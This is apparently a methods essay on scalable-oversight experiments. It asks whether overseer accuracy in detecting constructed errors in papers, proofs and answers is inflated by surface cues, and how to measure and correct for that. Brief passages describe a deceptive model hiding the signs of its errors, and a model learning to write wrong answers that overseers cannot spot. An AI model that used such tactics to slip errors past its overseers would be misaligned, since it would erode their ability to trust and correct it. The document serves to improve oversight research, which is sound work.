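For scientific papers, researchers have collected constructed and natural errors separately, but not yet in matched sets. *FLAWS* contains constructed errors, each of which undermines a central claim of a paper accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted one error into each of 448 papers, and GPT-5 did the same for 265, with some papers in both groups. The overseer model then ranks the passages most likely to contain a serious error. It succeeds if the inserted error is in its top three or, on a more lenient measure, its top ten.

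| Model | Error in top three | Error in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

These models date from 2025, and later ones may do better. The results weakly suggest that models can't easily recognise errors they inserted themselves. Gemini wrote 63% of the errors, so recognising them should have given it an advantage, but it came last on the more lenient measure. GPT-5 came first but wrote only 37% of the errors, so recognising its own work is unlikely to be the main reason.

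Accepted papers can also contain natural errors. A model that lists one of these instead of the inserted error gets no credit, so the score could understate how well models find errors. *FLAWS* used peer-reviewed papers to reduce this problem, but they can't eliminate it.

SPOT, a 2025 collection by Son and colleagues, uses natural errors instead. According to *FLAWS*, it contains 91 errors in 83 papers, found through withdrawal notices and PubPeer, a website where readers discuss problems in published work. Human annotators confirmed the errors, so such a collection is expensive to expand. Withdrawal notices often don't say exactly what was wrong, and PubPeer comments can be mistaken.

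SPOT has the same selection problem as the detected bugs. An author or reader had noticed each of its errors and thought it worth reporting, so these errors may be more serious or more visible than those still in the literature. But the authors had often missed them, and sometimes peer reviewers had too, so they are harder to find than errors that the first reader spots.

We would learn little about cues by comparing a model's scores on the two collections, because the papers, fields and types of error all differ. A better comparison would start with papers that their authors had corrected. The corrected version is the right answer, the original contains the natural error, and a model can insert a constructed error into the corrected version. Just and colleagues used bug fixes this way, although most corrections to papers probably change more than one passage.

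### Constructed and natural errors in FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws* contains both kinds of error, in five datasets. Recchia and colleagues obtained the wrong answers in several ways:

| Dataset | Subject | How the errors arose | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Maths and science | GPT-4 altered correct solutions, and the researchers checked and revised them | Constructed |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Science | GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions, and experts made most of them subtler | Constructed |
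| Python650 | Programming | GPT-4 inserted bugs into correct programs, and tests confirmed them | Constructed |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | GPT-4 tried to answer exam questions and got them wrong | Natural |
| CELS | Law, surgery and the Lojban language | Two GPT models argued for opposite answers to each question | In between |

The models in CELS had to defend an answer whether or not it was right, but nobody planted particular errors. Experts then marked each sentence. Some of the flawed sentences are ordinary mistakes, while others probably come from having to support a false conclusion. Python650 is also more mixed than it appears in the table, because it includes both programs and arguments about them. GPT-4 wrote some of the arguments while honestly looking for bugs and others in response to prompts that implied the conclusion.

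Adversarial MedQA gets its labels from an exam's answer key, so nobody had to notice an error for it to be included. But the selection problem returns when the 97 unreliable questions, on which neither clinician had agreed with the key, are left out. This removes 95 of the 255 answers that were wrong according to the key and only 2 of the 64 that were right. Some of those 95 may reflect a faulty key, but in others the clinicians probably made a mistake too, and those are the errors an overseer would find hardest to catch.

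In the later conference version, Recchia and colleagues measured how often models could identify the specific error in a wrong answer. The best score was 80% on Adversarial MedQA, which contains natural errors, compared with 69% on GPQA Diamond Plus and 87% on Modified TheoremQA, which contain constructed ones. The datasets cover such different subjects that we can't tell from these scores whether construction made errors easier to identify. Adding constructed errors to the same medical questions would allow a proper comparison.

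Recchia and colleagues also point out that the errors in their datasets may differ from those of deceptive models or of models trained to win debates. Natural errors are therefore a limited standard for judging constructed ones. An honest mistake involves no attempt to hide it, whereas a deceptive model might remove the signs, such as extra length, that reveal honest mistakes. In an experiment about deception, a carefully hidden constructed error could be more realistic than a natural one.

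## Does success in a blind test show that overseer accuracy is inflated?

Suppose that a guesser who can't see the questions picks out the constructed wrong answer in 80% of pairs, and that overseers who can see the questions score 85%. It is tempting to conclude that the overseers owe much of their 85% to cues and would do far worse on a model's real mistakes. This conclusion depends on three premises:

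1. The guesser succeeded by using cues and not by doing the task.
2. The overseers use the same cues when they see the whole item.
3. The errors that the overseers will meet in practice lack those cues.

Overseer accuracy is inflated if it is higher when errors carry cues than when the same errors don't. Showing this requires only premises 1 and 2. Predicting that overseers will do worse on real mistakes also requires premise 3.

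Even an overseer who uses a cue may gain nothing from it. One who finds every error by checking the work would score 100% with or without the cue, and one who misreads the cue would score lower because of it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) lists a preference for longer answers among the known biases of language models that act as judges. If the constructed wrong answers are longer, such a judge will sometimes choose them for their length, and its accuracy will be lower than without the cue. The inflation is then negative, even though a guesser who rejects longer answers would do well on the same set.

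### Did the guesser use cues?

A classifier given only word counts and negations can't do the task, so its success must come from surface features. Premise 1 is much less certain when the guesser is a person or a language model.

In a 2025 study of reasoning models, Balepur and colleagues gave 12 language models the answer options, but not the questions, for 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason before answering raised scores in only 15 of the 36 model-test pairs, and longer reasoning helped only slightly. Taken alone, the small effect of reasoning would be consistent with models noticing a cue immediately and having little to reason about.

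The content of the reasoning points the other way. Balepur and colleagues read 180 pieces of reasoning about ARC items, from three of the models, and found five strategies:

| Strategy | Example from a model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Recall a fact | Needing energy to survive is a universal truth |
| Reject a false option | Rabbits eat plants, not mice |
| Name a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
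| Guess the missing question | The question probably asks how to get reliable results |
| Use a shallow cue | 1.5 is the only number with a 5 in it |

Balepur and colleagues regard only the shallow cues as a way to avoid doing the task. In an oversight experiment, a guesser who rejects an answer because rabbits don't eat mice has found the error, as the overseer should. Patterns among the options are harder to classify. Noticing that three options are non-renewable resources takes some knowledge of science, but is otherwise much like noticing that three options belong in a kitchen, which Balepur and colleagues treat elsewhere as a shallow cue.

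Shallow cues were also not what distinguished the successful guesses. On ARC they were more common when the model chose a wrong option, and on MMLU no strategy predicted success or failure. When a model guessed the missing question, the result depended strongly on whether it had chosen the right option:

| | Guess matched the real question, right option chosen | Guess matched the real question, wrong option chosen |
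|---|---|---|
| ARC | 83% | 9% |
| MMLU | 77% | 13% |

Balepur and colleagues take this as evidence that models often succeed by working out the question and then answering it. But some of the gap would appear even if guessing the question didn't help the model choose an answer. A model that picks an option for a bad reason and then makes up a question to fit it will often arrive at the real question if the option is right, because the real question fits that option too. If the option is wrong, the model will usually make up a different question.

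The written reasoning may also misrepresent how a model chose. Balepur and colleagues checked for this in three ways. The models mostly kept the answers they had given without reasoning, and GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option a model had chosen more than 90% of the time. When the researchers altered the options of 42 ARC items, for example by duplicating the right one, the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. Balepur and colleagues still treat the reasoning only as "soft evidence", and a duplicated option is so obvious that this last result is weak evidence about subtler cues. They also can't rule out that the models had seen the items in training, although no guessed question matched the original exactly.

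When Balepur and colleagues used the *BenchMarker* toolkit to exclude every blind success in which the models had worked out the question, the share of TruthfulQA items with a shortcut fell from 83% to 6%. That 6% surely underestimates how many items contain a cue. The classifier that Namjoo and colleagues built from six surface features can't work out any question, yet it was right about 68.9% of the answers in the two-option version. A model can infer that a question concerns a common misconception and also detect that one answer begins with "No". The model might also have memorized the question, since the toolkit found online copies of 47% of the TruthfulQA items it sampled.

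Changing a suspected cue gives better evidence of whether a model used it than reading the model's reasoning. One ARC item asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only option not from a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues then replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a right answer, and the model switched to the glass bottle as the new odd one out. This is only one item, but the switch leaves little doubt that the model had used a cue.

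### Does the overseer use the same cues?

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue that a blind guesser's success is weak evidence of how a model with the whole item reaches its answers. In their thought experiment, a person who learns a task from examples with the context removed has to rely on cues, but the same person, given the full examples, might learn to do the task properly and never need the cues.

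They tested the argument on SNLI and a related dataset in which a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. They selected items that a partial-input classifier or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly, since these were most likely to contain cues. They then rewrote the context by hand so that the correct label changed, and left the sentence with the suspected cue unchanged.

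One such sentence is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original context put the girl in a lush green field, which contradicts the sentence. In the new context, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the sentence follows from it. A model that relied on a cue in the sentence would still label it a contradiction.

| | SNLI | Related dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-input model, original test items | 70% | 65% |
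| Full-input model, original test items | 91% | 82% |
| Full-input model, 300 edited items | 73% | about 76% |
| Word-based model with full input, 300 edited items | 16% | 24% |

The full-input model in the second and third rows is RoBERTa, an older language model that Srikanth and Rudinger had trained on the unedited data, including the cues. It evidently used the context in most cases. The word-based model scored far below chance because it couldn't use the context.

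The results don't rule out some use of cues. Srikanth and Rudinger describe RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited items as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when the edit turned a neutral sentence into one that follows from the context. Overall accuracy on SNLI fell from 91% to 73%, which may mean that cues misled the model on the edited items, or that those items were harder for other reasons. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that blind tests are "agnostic warning signs", because they show that a model could be ignoring the context but not that it is.

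Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, reached a more mixed conclusion with a test that needs no handwritten edits. They replaced one part of an item with the same part of a random other item, so the two parts were unrelated. A model that uses both parts should then change its prediction to "neutral" or whatever label means "unrelated". They preferred this to deleting a part, since a model trained on whole items may behave oddly when a part is missing. The same concern applies to the reward models that Xu and colleagues tested, whose scores changed little when the maths problem was removed.

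| Dataset | Partial-input model's lead over always choosing the most common label | Full-input models changed their prediction |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | About 10 points | 97–100% of the time |
| MultiNLI | About 20 to 30 points | 47–82% of the time |
| Three sets of reading questions | 32 to 71 points | Over 95% of the time |

In the last column, models trained on the reading questions nearly always detected the swapped part, while models trained on MultiNLI often did not. If blind accuracy indicated how much full-input models rely on cues, the reading questions should have had the worst results.

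How a model learns the task can also matter. GPT-3 changed its prediction on MultiNLI 93% of the time when it had seen no solved examples, but only 62% of the time after seeing nine, even though its ordinary accuracy rose. Elazar and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 may have memorised some of the data. Or it may have learned cues from the examples. If so, an overseer who sees labelled items or gets feedback during an experiment could also come to rely on cues.

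Newer models provide some weaker evidence. Balepur and colleagues read the reasoning of models that could see the whole question and found shallow cues, but the models usually used them as a check after solving the problem. One model, for example, noted that some of the proposed speeds for a turtle were too fast. In *BenchMarker*, ten models given the full question averaged 77% both on items with a shortcut and on items without one. If the models had used the shortcuts, we would expect higher accuracy on the items that had them, unless those items were also harder.

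### Testing a particular overseer

The experimenter can test whether an overseer uses a cue by changing the cue without changing the errors. Ideally, each pair has three versions: one with the cue as constructed, one without it, and one in which the right answer has it. Each overseer sees one version of each pair, chosen at random.

Measuring inflation requires the version without the cue. Suppose two groups of overseers both score 80% with the original cue and 60% with the cue reversed. The first group checks every pair and finds the error in 40% of them. When it doesn't find the error, it follows the cue a third of the time and guesses otherwise. The second group follows the cue in 20% of pairs without checking, then checks the rest and judges 75% of those correctly. Without the cue, the first group would guess whenever it didn't find the error and score 70%, while the second would check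 every pair and score 75%. The original cue therefore inflates accuracy by 10 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second.

| Overseers | Cue as constructed | Cue reversed | Cue removed | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue only when checking fails | 80% | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Sometimes follow the cue instead of checking | 80% | 60% | 75% | 5 points |

Reversing the cue is still the more sensitive test for an effect, because a 20-point difference is easier to detect than a 5- or 10-point one.

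Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, designed a similar test for language models that compare two summaries of a document. Only the labels attached to the summaries change. The judge gets no labels, true labels, swapped labels, or a placebo badge that looks credible but carries no information. In a fifth condition, it gets the swapped labels first and then the true ones. Tapwal and colleagues call a judge cue-invariant if neither its verdicts nor its explanations change.

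A label is easy to swap because it is outside the text, but most cues in constructed wrong answers are part of the wording. Removing them means editing the answers, and the editing itself could change overseers' verdicts. As a placebo, experimenters can make equally large edits that leave the cue in place. If these edits change the verdicts as much as removing the cue does, the cue was not responsible for the change.

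Removing a cue sometimes makes little difference to accuracy. Ovcharov describes work by Watson and colleagues on predicting the outcomes of 33,158 claims at British employment tribunals. The judgments contained language that gave the outcome away, but prediction was almost as accurate after the researchers removed it. Discarding the judgments with such language would have been a different test, because the remaining cases might have been easier or harder to predict for unrelated reasons.

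Asking overseers what they relied on would be simpler but can produce badly incomplete answers. Marioriyad and colleagues told six language models that one of two answers dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapped the dates. On 100 pairs of factual answers, the swap changed the rate at which GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, yet it never mentioned the dates in its reasons. Qwen3-235B's rate changed by a similar amount, and it mentioned the dates 57% of the time. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's rate changed by 71 points, and it never mentioned the dates.

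Asking the overseer to state the flaw is more useful, because the experimenter can compare the answer with the record of the planted error. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of check to language models that assess software for security vulnerabilities. It counts a correct verdict with faulty reasoning as a failure, one that ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal.

Suppose overseers judge 100 pairs and correctly state the planted flaw in 60. If they guessed on the other 40, they would get about 20 of those right. If they get 32 right, something besides guessing must have helped them. They may have picked up on a cue, or sensed that something was wrong without being able to say what.

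An overseer who states the flaw correctly may still have relied on a cue. An awkward sentence may have shown them where to look, and finding the error then takes much less skill. Tapwal and colleagues have judges write down their evidence for each criterion before comparing the summaries, and the judges can't change these notes afterwards. This made their judges less sensitive to the labels. In an oversight experiment, it would at least prevent an overseer from choosing an answer first and inventing a flaw afterwards. The experimenter would still have to remove the cue to find out whether it guided the overseer's search.

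### Will real errors lack the cues?

If a classifier trained on constructed errors does no better than chance on natural errors from the same questions, the natural errors probably lack the cue it learned. This is the main evidence for premise 3 that comparing right answers, constructed errors and natural errors can provide. It is not evidence that the overseer uses the cue. Constructed errors could contain a strong cue that natural errors lack, and the experiment could still predict performance on natural errors well if its overseers ignored the cue.

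The comparison also covers only natural errors collected from existing models. A later model may make different kinds of mistakes or write them up differently. Oversight can cause such a change. If a model is trained on the verdicts of overseers who distrust long answers, it may learn to write shorter wrong answers. Overseers could then no longer use length to spot its errors, even though the original comparison correctly showed that length helped.

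Some tasks have no labelled natural errors to compare with the constructed ones. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, for example, the researchers had no complete list of the errors in a model's reasoning about code, so they tested their automatic judge on errors they had injected into valid reasoning before using it on real reasoning. They also checked that their categories of error correspond to failures in real reasoning. That supports their choice of errors, but it wouldn't reveal whether the injection left a trace that makes the artificial errors easier to detect. Having experts mark a sample of the real reasoning would be a more direct check.

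### When the blind guesser fails

A failed blind test also does not prove that a set has no cues, as Feng and colleagues show with two altered versions of SNLI.

For one version, they made three copies of each item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its first sentence with that label. An item might then consist of the word "Entailment" followed by "Animals are outdoors". A classifier that sees only the second sentences can't beat chance, because each one appears with all three labels, but a classifier that sees both parts can get the answer from the first.

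A blind test on the first sentence alone would expose this trick at once. Their other version, the one with code words, defeats both tests because every row and every column of the full code contains all three labels:

| | B in the second sentence | D in the second sentence | F in the second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the first** | Implies | Neither | Contradicts |
| **C in the first** | Contradicts | Implies | Neither |
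| **E in the first** | Neither | Contradicts | Implies |

A model that writes wrong answers could easily leave a cue of this kind. For example, it might always give the last number in a maths question as its wrong answer. These numbers would look arbitrary to a guesser who sees only the answers. But an overseer who sees the question could learn within a few dozen items to reject any answer that repeats the question's last number, without doing any maths.

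The experimenter can look for such cues by telling the guesser a little about how the question and answer are related, such as how many words they share or whether the answer's number appears in the question. Feng and colleagues did something similar when they gave a classifier one noun from the hidden caption. This approach works only for relationships that someone thinks to try. The swapping test that Elazar and colleagues used isn't a reliable substitute because, as they point out, a model that relies on shared words would do very well on it, since two unrelated texts share few words.

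Low blind accuracy is still somewhat reassuring. In the experiments by Elazar and colleagues, where partial-input models led by less than 10 points, nearly all the full-input models responded to the swapped part. But a guesser can also fail because it is too weak, so low accuracy shows only that one guesser found no usable cue in the part it saw.

Success in a blind test supports the conclusion that the visible part of the items contains information about which answer is wrong. If the guesser could not have done the task, that information is a cue. The claim that overseer accuracy is inflated is broader and less firmly supported, because it also requires that accuracy fall when the experimenter removes the cue. Such a fall is evidence of inflation even if every blind guesser failed. Whether the overseers would then do worse in practice depends on the errors they encounter there.

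## Correcting and reporting overseer accuracy when cues are present

An experimenter who finds cues after an experiment has ended can't always have the overseers judge the same errors again with the cues removed. The verdicts already collected can still give a rough estimate of how much the cues affected accuracy, if the experimenter knows which items had a cue or at least how many did.

### Separate scores for cued and cue-free items

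The simplest approach is to report one score for the items with a cue and another for the rest. Gururangan and colleagues did something similar in 2018. They called the SNLI items that their classifier had labelled correctly without the caption Easy and the others Hard. They then scored three leading models of the time, which saw both sentences, on each part:

| Model | All items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
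| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on cues. The table shows how much of each overall score comes from items that a guesser could solve without the caption, but it doesn't prove their conclusion on its own, because the Easy items might be easier even for a model that ignores cues.

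In an oversight experiment, suppose that 30% of the items carry a cue, and that overseers are right on 95% of those and 70% of the others. Their overall accuracy is

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.775

If the cued items are otherwise like the rest, the overseers would score 70% on the full set without cues, so the cues inflate their score by 7.5 percentage points. The overall score also depends on how many cues the writer of the wrong answers happened to leave. If 60% of the items had cues, the same overseers would score 85% overall but still 70% on the cue-free items.

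### Finding the items that carry a cue

When items have only two options, one blind guess per item is a poor way to separate cued items from uncued ones. Suppose a guesser picks the right answer in 60% of pairs. If it is always right on cued pairs and guesses at random on the rest, the share of pairs with a usable cue, *k*, is (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.20. In every 100 pairs, it gets 20 right from cues and 40 right by luck, so only a third of the pairs it gets right are cued.

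This misclassification hides much of the effect of the cues. Suppose that overseers score 95% on cued pairs and 70% on the others. They will score about 78% on the pairs the guesser got right, because two-thirds of those pairs have no cue, and 70% on the pairs it got wrong. The measured gap is then 8.3 points instead of 25. Dividing it by one-third recovers the 25 points but also triples the sampling error.

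Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with a test that makes mistakes. Their standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) apply to language models that grade answers. Here the "disease" is a cue. Let *p* be the share of items that the blind test flags, *q*₁ the share of cued items that it flags, and *q*₀ the share of cue-free items that it correctly leaves alone. Then

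*k* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

With one guess per pair, *p* is 0.60, *q*₁ is 1 and *q*₀ is 0.5, which again gives 0.20. The denominator is Youden's *J*, a measure of test quality. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the estimate becomes unstable when *J* is small. Here *J* is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles any sampling error in *p*.

Repeated guesses improve the test. If the experimenter flags a pair only when several independent guesses are all correct, fewer cue-free pairs get through by luck:

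| Correct guesses required | Pairs flagged | Flagged pairs that are cued | 95% interval for *k*, from 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 60% | 33% | 6–34% |
| 3 of 3 | 30% | 67% | 13–27% |
| 5 of 5 | 22.5% | 89% | 14–26% |

Asking the same model five times doesn't provide five independent guesses, because a consistent but arbitrary preference would affect all five. Different kinds of guessers are better, though they may still share some preferences. But if a pair counts as having a cue only when every guesser is right, a pair with a cue that only one of them can use will count as cue-free.

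A classifier can give each item a graded score instead of a flag. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* describes training a language model on part of a test set, then scoring each unseen item by the probability the model assigns to the right option. A pair with a blatant cue might score 0.95 and another pair 0.55, a difference that a single guess would miss.

A high blind score can also come from knowledge of the subject. The same paper therefore subtracts the score the model got before training on the set, which leaves roughly what it learned from patterns in the set. On multiple-choice questions about filmed scenes in VSI-Bench, training raised the blind score from 25.5 to 39.1. On MMMU, a collection of university-level questions about images, the score barely changed, from 34.2 to 33.6, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the questions without the images. Blind success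 on MMMU therefore seems to come mostly from knowledge.

For constructed wrong answers, this subtraction would help separate the writer's habits from statements that a knowledgeable reader can reject. But it would also remove any cue that an untrained model already recognises, such as a style typical of machine-written text. Reporting the score with and without the subtraction would show how much the score depends on it.

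### A correction and its range

An experimenter who knows only the share of cued items can still estimate what overseers would have scored without the cues. Let *A* be their measured accuracy and *u* their accuracy on cue-free items. If they use every cue, they score 100% on the cued share *k*, so

*A* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*u*

and therefore

*u* = (*A* − *k*) ÷ (1 − *k*)

If *A* is 0.80 and *k* is 0.20, the corrected accuracy is 0.60 ÷ 0.80, or 75%.

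The formula assumes that the overseers use every cue and that the cued items are otherwise typical. If the overseers use no cues, their measured accuracy of 80% needs no correction. The experimenter usually doesn't know how often they use the cues, so it is best to report the range from 75% to 80%.

The range is wider if the cued items aren't typical. If their errors are unusually subtle and overseers could only guess at them without cues, accuracy over the whole set would be 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.75, or 70%. Uncertainty about *k* also matters. If a single guess on each of 200 pairs puts *k* between 6% and 34%, the correction formula gives an accuracy between 70% and 79%.

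The formula also gives 75% when every pair has a weak cue, rather than some pairs having a cue and others none. If the cue correctly identifies the wrong answer in 60% of pairs, and overseers find the real error in half of the pairs and follow the cue in the rest, they score 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60, or 80%. Without the cue, they would guess on the rest and score 75%, which matches the formula. The two match at any blind accuracy, as long as overseers use the cue only when they haven't found the error and know nothing else about the pair.

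That last condition is a familiar weakness of corrections for guessing. Frary's teaching module *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* describes the usual practice in educational testing of subtracting a proportion of the wrong answers from the right ones. With two options the proportion is one, so 60 right and 40 wrong answers give a corrected score of 20, the same 20% as before. In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, Lord (1974) calls the assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". Overseers too may suspect that a step is wrong without being sure.

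Perception researchers abandoned the same formula for a related reason. It treats detection as all or nothing and uses the false-alarm rate to estimate how many hits were lucky guesses. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* explains that the resulting measure changes when people merely become readier to say yes. For example, an observer with a constant sensitivity (*d*′) of 1 could have 50% hits and 16% false alarms, which the formula converts to 41% true detection. If the same observer says yes more often and has 84% hits and 50% false alarms, the formula gives 68%.

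Signal detection theory gives a different estimate of the inflation. Suppose that the overseers form a graded impression of each answer, combining the cue with independent evidence of an error and weighing each by how reliable it is. If *B* is the blind accuracy on pairs, then

*z*(*u*)² = *z*(*A*)² − *z*(*B*)²

With *A* at 80% and *B* at 60%, *z*(*u*) is √(0.84² − 0.25²), or about 0.80, which corresponds to an accuracy of 79%. The inflation is then about 1 point instead of 5, because a weak cue adds little to much stronger evidence. The measured scores alone aren't enough to tell which model is closer to how the overseers worked.

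### When cues hide a method's benefit

Many oversight experiments compare overseers with and without some form of help, such as a debate. Cues can make the help look less useful than it is. In this invented example, 40% of the items carry a cue:

| Items | Unaided accuracy | Aided accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cued (40%) | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Cue-free (60%) | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| All | 72% | 83% | 11 points |

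Unaided overseers already do so well on the cued items that help can add little. A reader who sees only the bottom row would underestimate how much help improves accuracy on errors without cues.

Applying the correction formula to both groups overcorrects here because it assumes that both score 100% on the cued items. It gives 53% for unaided overseers and 72% for aided ones, a gain of 18 points. Using the same *k* for both groups divides the difference between them by 1 − *k*, so the correction can enlarge a difference but not reverse it.

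This is a problem if the groups use cues to different extents. Suppose again that 40% of items are cued, and that unaided overseers use every cue and score 80%. Aided overseers are so busy with the debate's arguments that they use none, and they score 78%. Without cues, the unaided group would score 67% and the aided group still 78%, so the debate helps by 11 points. The formula lowers the scores to 67% and 63%, which makes the debate look harmful.

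Fiedler found a similar failure when language models judged whether other models' answers were correct. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. In this subject, assuming that a judge is equally reliable for both models gave a confidently negative estimate of the difference in accuracy when the real difference was positive. In one of Fiedler's simulations with a large gap in *J*, using one correction for both models did worse than no correction at all. For the same reason, an oversight experimenter should estimate the effect of cues separately for aided and unaided overseers.

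Cues can also exaggerate a method's benefit if the method teaches people or models to use them. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* reports that training a video model on 10,000 questions similar to those in VSI-Bench raised its score by 20.4 points. Its score without the video rose by 18.8 points, so most of the improvement could have come from regularities in the text. After hand-written filters removed 54% of the questions, the same training raised the score by 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without it. The part of the gain that needed the video therefore grew from 1.6 points to 5.7.

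A comparison can be weak even after cues are removed. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) criticises experiments that compare debate with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. An overseer who always hears both sides should do better than one who often hears only the wrong side, so a win for debate is unsurprising even on cue-free items.

### Regression with a cue score

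When items have graded cue scores, a regression can use all of them without an arbitrary cutoff. Let *M* be 1 for aided overseers and 0 for unaided ones, and let *S* be the item's cue score, set so that 0 means no cue. A logistic regression then fits

log(odds of a correct verdict) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*M* + *b*₂*S* + *b*₃*MS*

The coefficient *b*₁ is the effect of the method on items without cues, *b*₂ is the effect of the cue on unaided overseers, and *b*₃ is how much the method changes the cue's effect. If the score is a classifier's probability for the right answer in a pair, the experimenter should first subtract 0.5 from it, because a probability of 0.5 favors neither answer. Negative values then mean that the cue favors the wrong answer.

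The interaction term *b*₃ is easy to misread because it compares odds ratios, not gains in accuracy. In the table above, help doubles the odds of a correct verdict on cue-free items, from 1.5 to 3, and multiplies them by 2.1 on cued items, from 9 to 19. This puts *b*₃ close to zero, although help raises accuracy by 15 points on cue-free items and by only 5 on cued items. A non-significant interaction therefore doesn't mean that cues had no effect on the measured gain in accuracy. Reporting each group's predicted accuracy at *S* = 0 avoids this confusion.

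In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a regression of this kind in an oversight experiment. They had five language models check restaurant recommendations against excerpts from customers' reviews. Each recommendation either met all of the user's criteria or broke exactly one. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same while varying whether each excerpt named its restaurant and how detailed an account of the checking came with the recommendation, from none to a step-by-step claim that everything had been verified.

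The researchers used a regression to model whether the overseer rejected a correct recommendation, based on level of detail, labelling and the interaction between them. Each further level of detail multiplied the odds of a wrongful rejection by 1.44, and labelling the excerpts multiplied them by 0.34. The experiment had 4,551 judgements but only 19 tasks, so the researchers calculated the uncertainty by task. When they repeated the analysis leaving out each task in turn, the factor for detail stayed between 1.40 and 1.49. An experimenter studying cues could use the same design with a cue score in place of the level of detail.

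If the cue score is noisy, some cued items will have scores near zero, and the regression's predicted accuracy for cue-free items will still include some help from cues. If nearly every item has a strong cue, the prediction at *S* = 0 is an extrapolation.

### Are the cue-free items comparable?

A lower score on cue-free items may be due to those items being harder rather than to the missing cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the Easy part of SNLI includes reasoning that a good model should handle, such as knowing that a dog is an animal. Removing items can also change the mix of questions. The filters for VSI-Bench removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones.

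Mislabelled items can also lower measured accuracy on the cue-free pairs. If the answer labelled wrong is right, a guesser who knows the subject will tend to choose against the key, so the item will end up among those that look cue-free. Suppose overseers are right on 80% of correctly labelled pairs and choose the key's answer on only 20% of pairs with reversed labels. If a tenth of the cue-free pairs have reversed labels, measured accuracy on the cue-free pairs is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 74%. The six-point drop would look like the effect of removing cues.

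The human review of *Tampered ML* by Ebadian and colleagues suggests that this could be a serious problem, because reviewers rejected far more of the pairs that all three top models had failed. In most of the rejected pairs, reviewers saw the edited method as a legitimate alternative or a trade-off, not as clearly worse. These models had the full research context, so the result is about hard items, not cue-free ones. But a guesser who relies partly on subject knowledge could sort items similarly.

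Some checks take fairly little effort. Experts can review a random sample from each part without knowing which part an item came from, and the experimenter can compare the parts within each topic and type of error. Removing the same number of items at random, as *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* does, also helps, because it shows how much accuracy changes when the choice of items has nothing to do with cues. None of these checks fully rules out a difference in difficulty between the parts. When overseers are still available, randomly assigning them to versions of the same errors with and without the cue gives much better evidence.

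### Credit only for naming the flaw

An experimenter can also require overseers to say what is wrong with an answer before crediting them for rejecting it. An overseer who rejects an answer because it is too long can't easily guess that the actual flaw is, for example, a method tested on its own training data.

Ebadian and colleagues wrote a strict rule for exact matches when they audited models' reasons. A single criticism has to cover both the planted change and the harm it does, so the judge model can't combine separate remarks into a match. A complaint about the original version of the detail doesn't count, and in doubtful cases the judge has to choose the lower grade.

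The strictness of the matching rule affects weaker models more. Among answers that were right in only one order of presentation, Claude Opus 4.7 gave an exact match 92.6% of the time and MiniMax M2.5 73.5%. The choice of judge also matters. Ebadian and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro reassess 80 reasons that the original judge, Opus 4.7, had not counted as exact. Its verdicts matched Opus's on 57 of them and were more lenient overall. Any score that depends on naming the flaw should therefore be reported with the matching rule, the judge's name and a human-checked sample.

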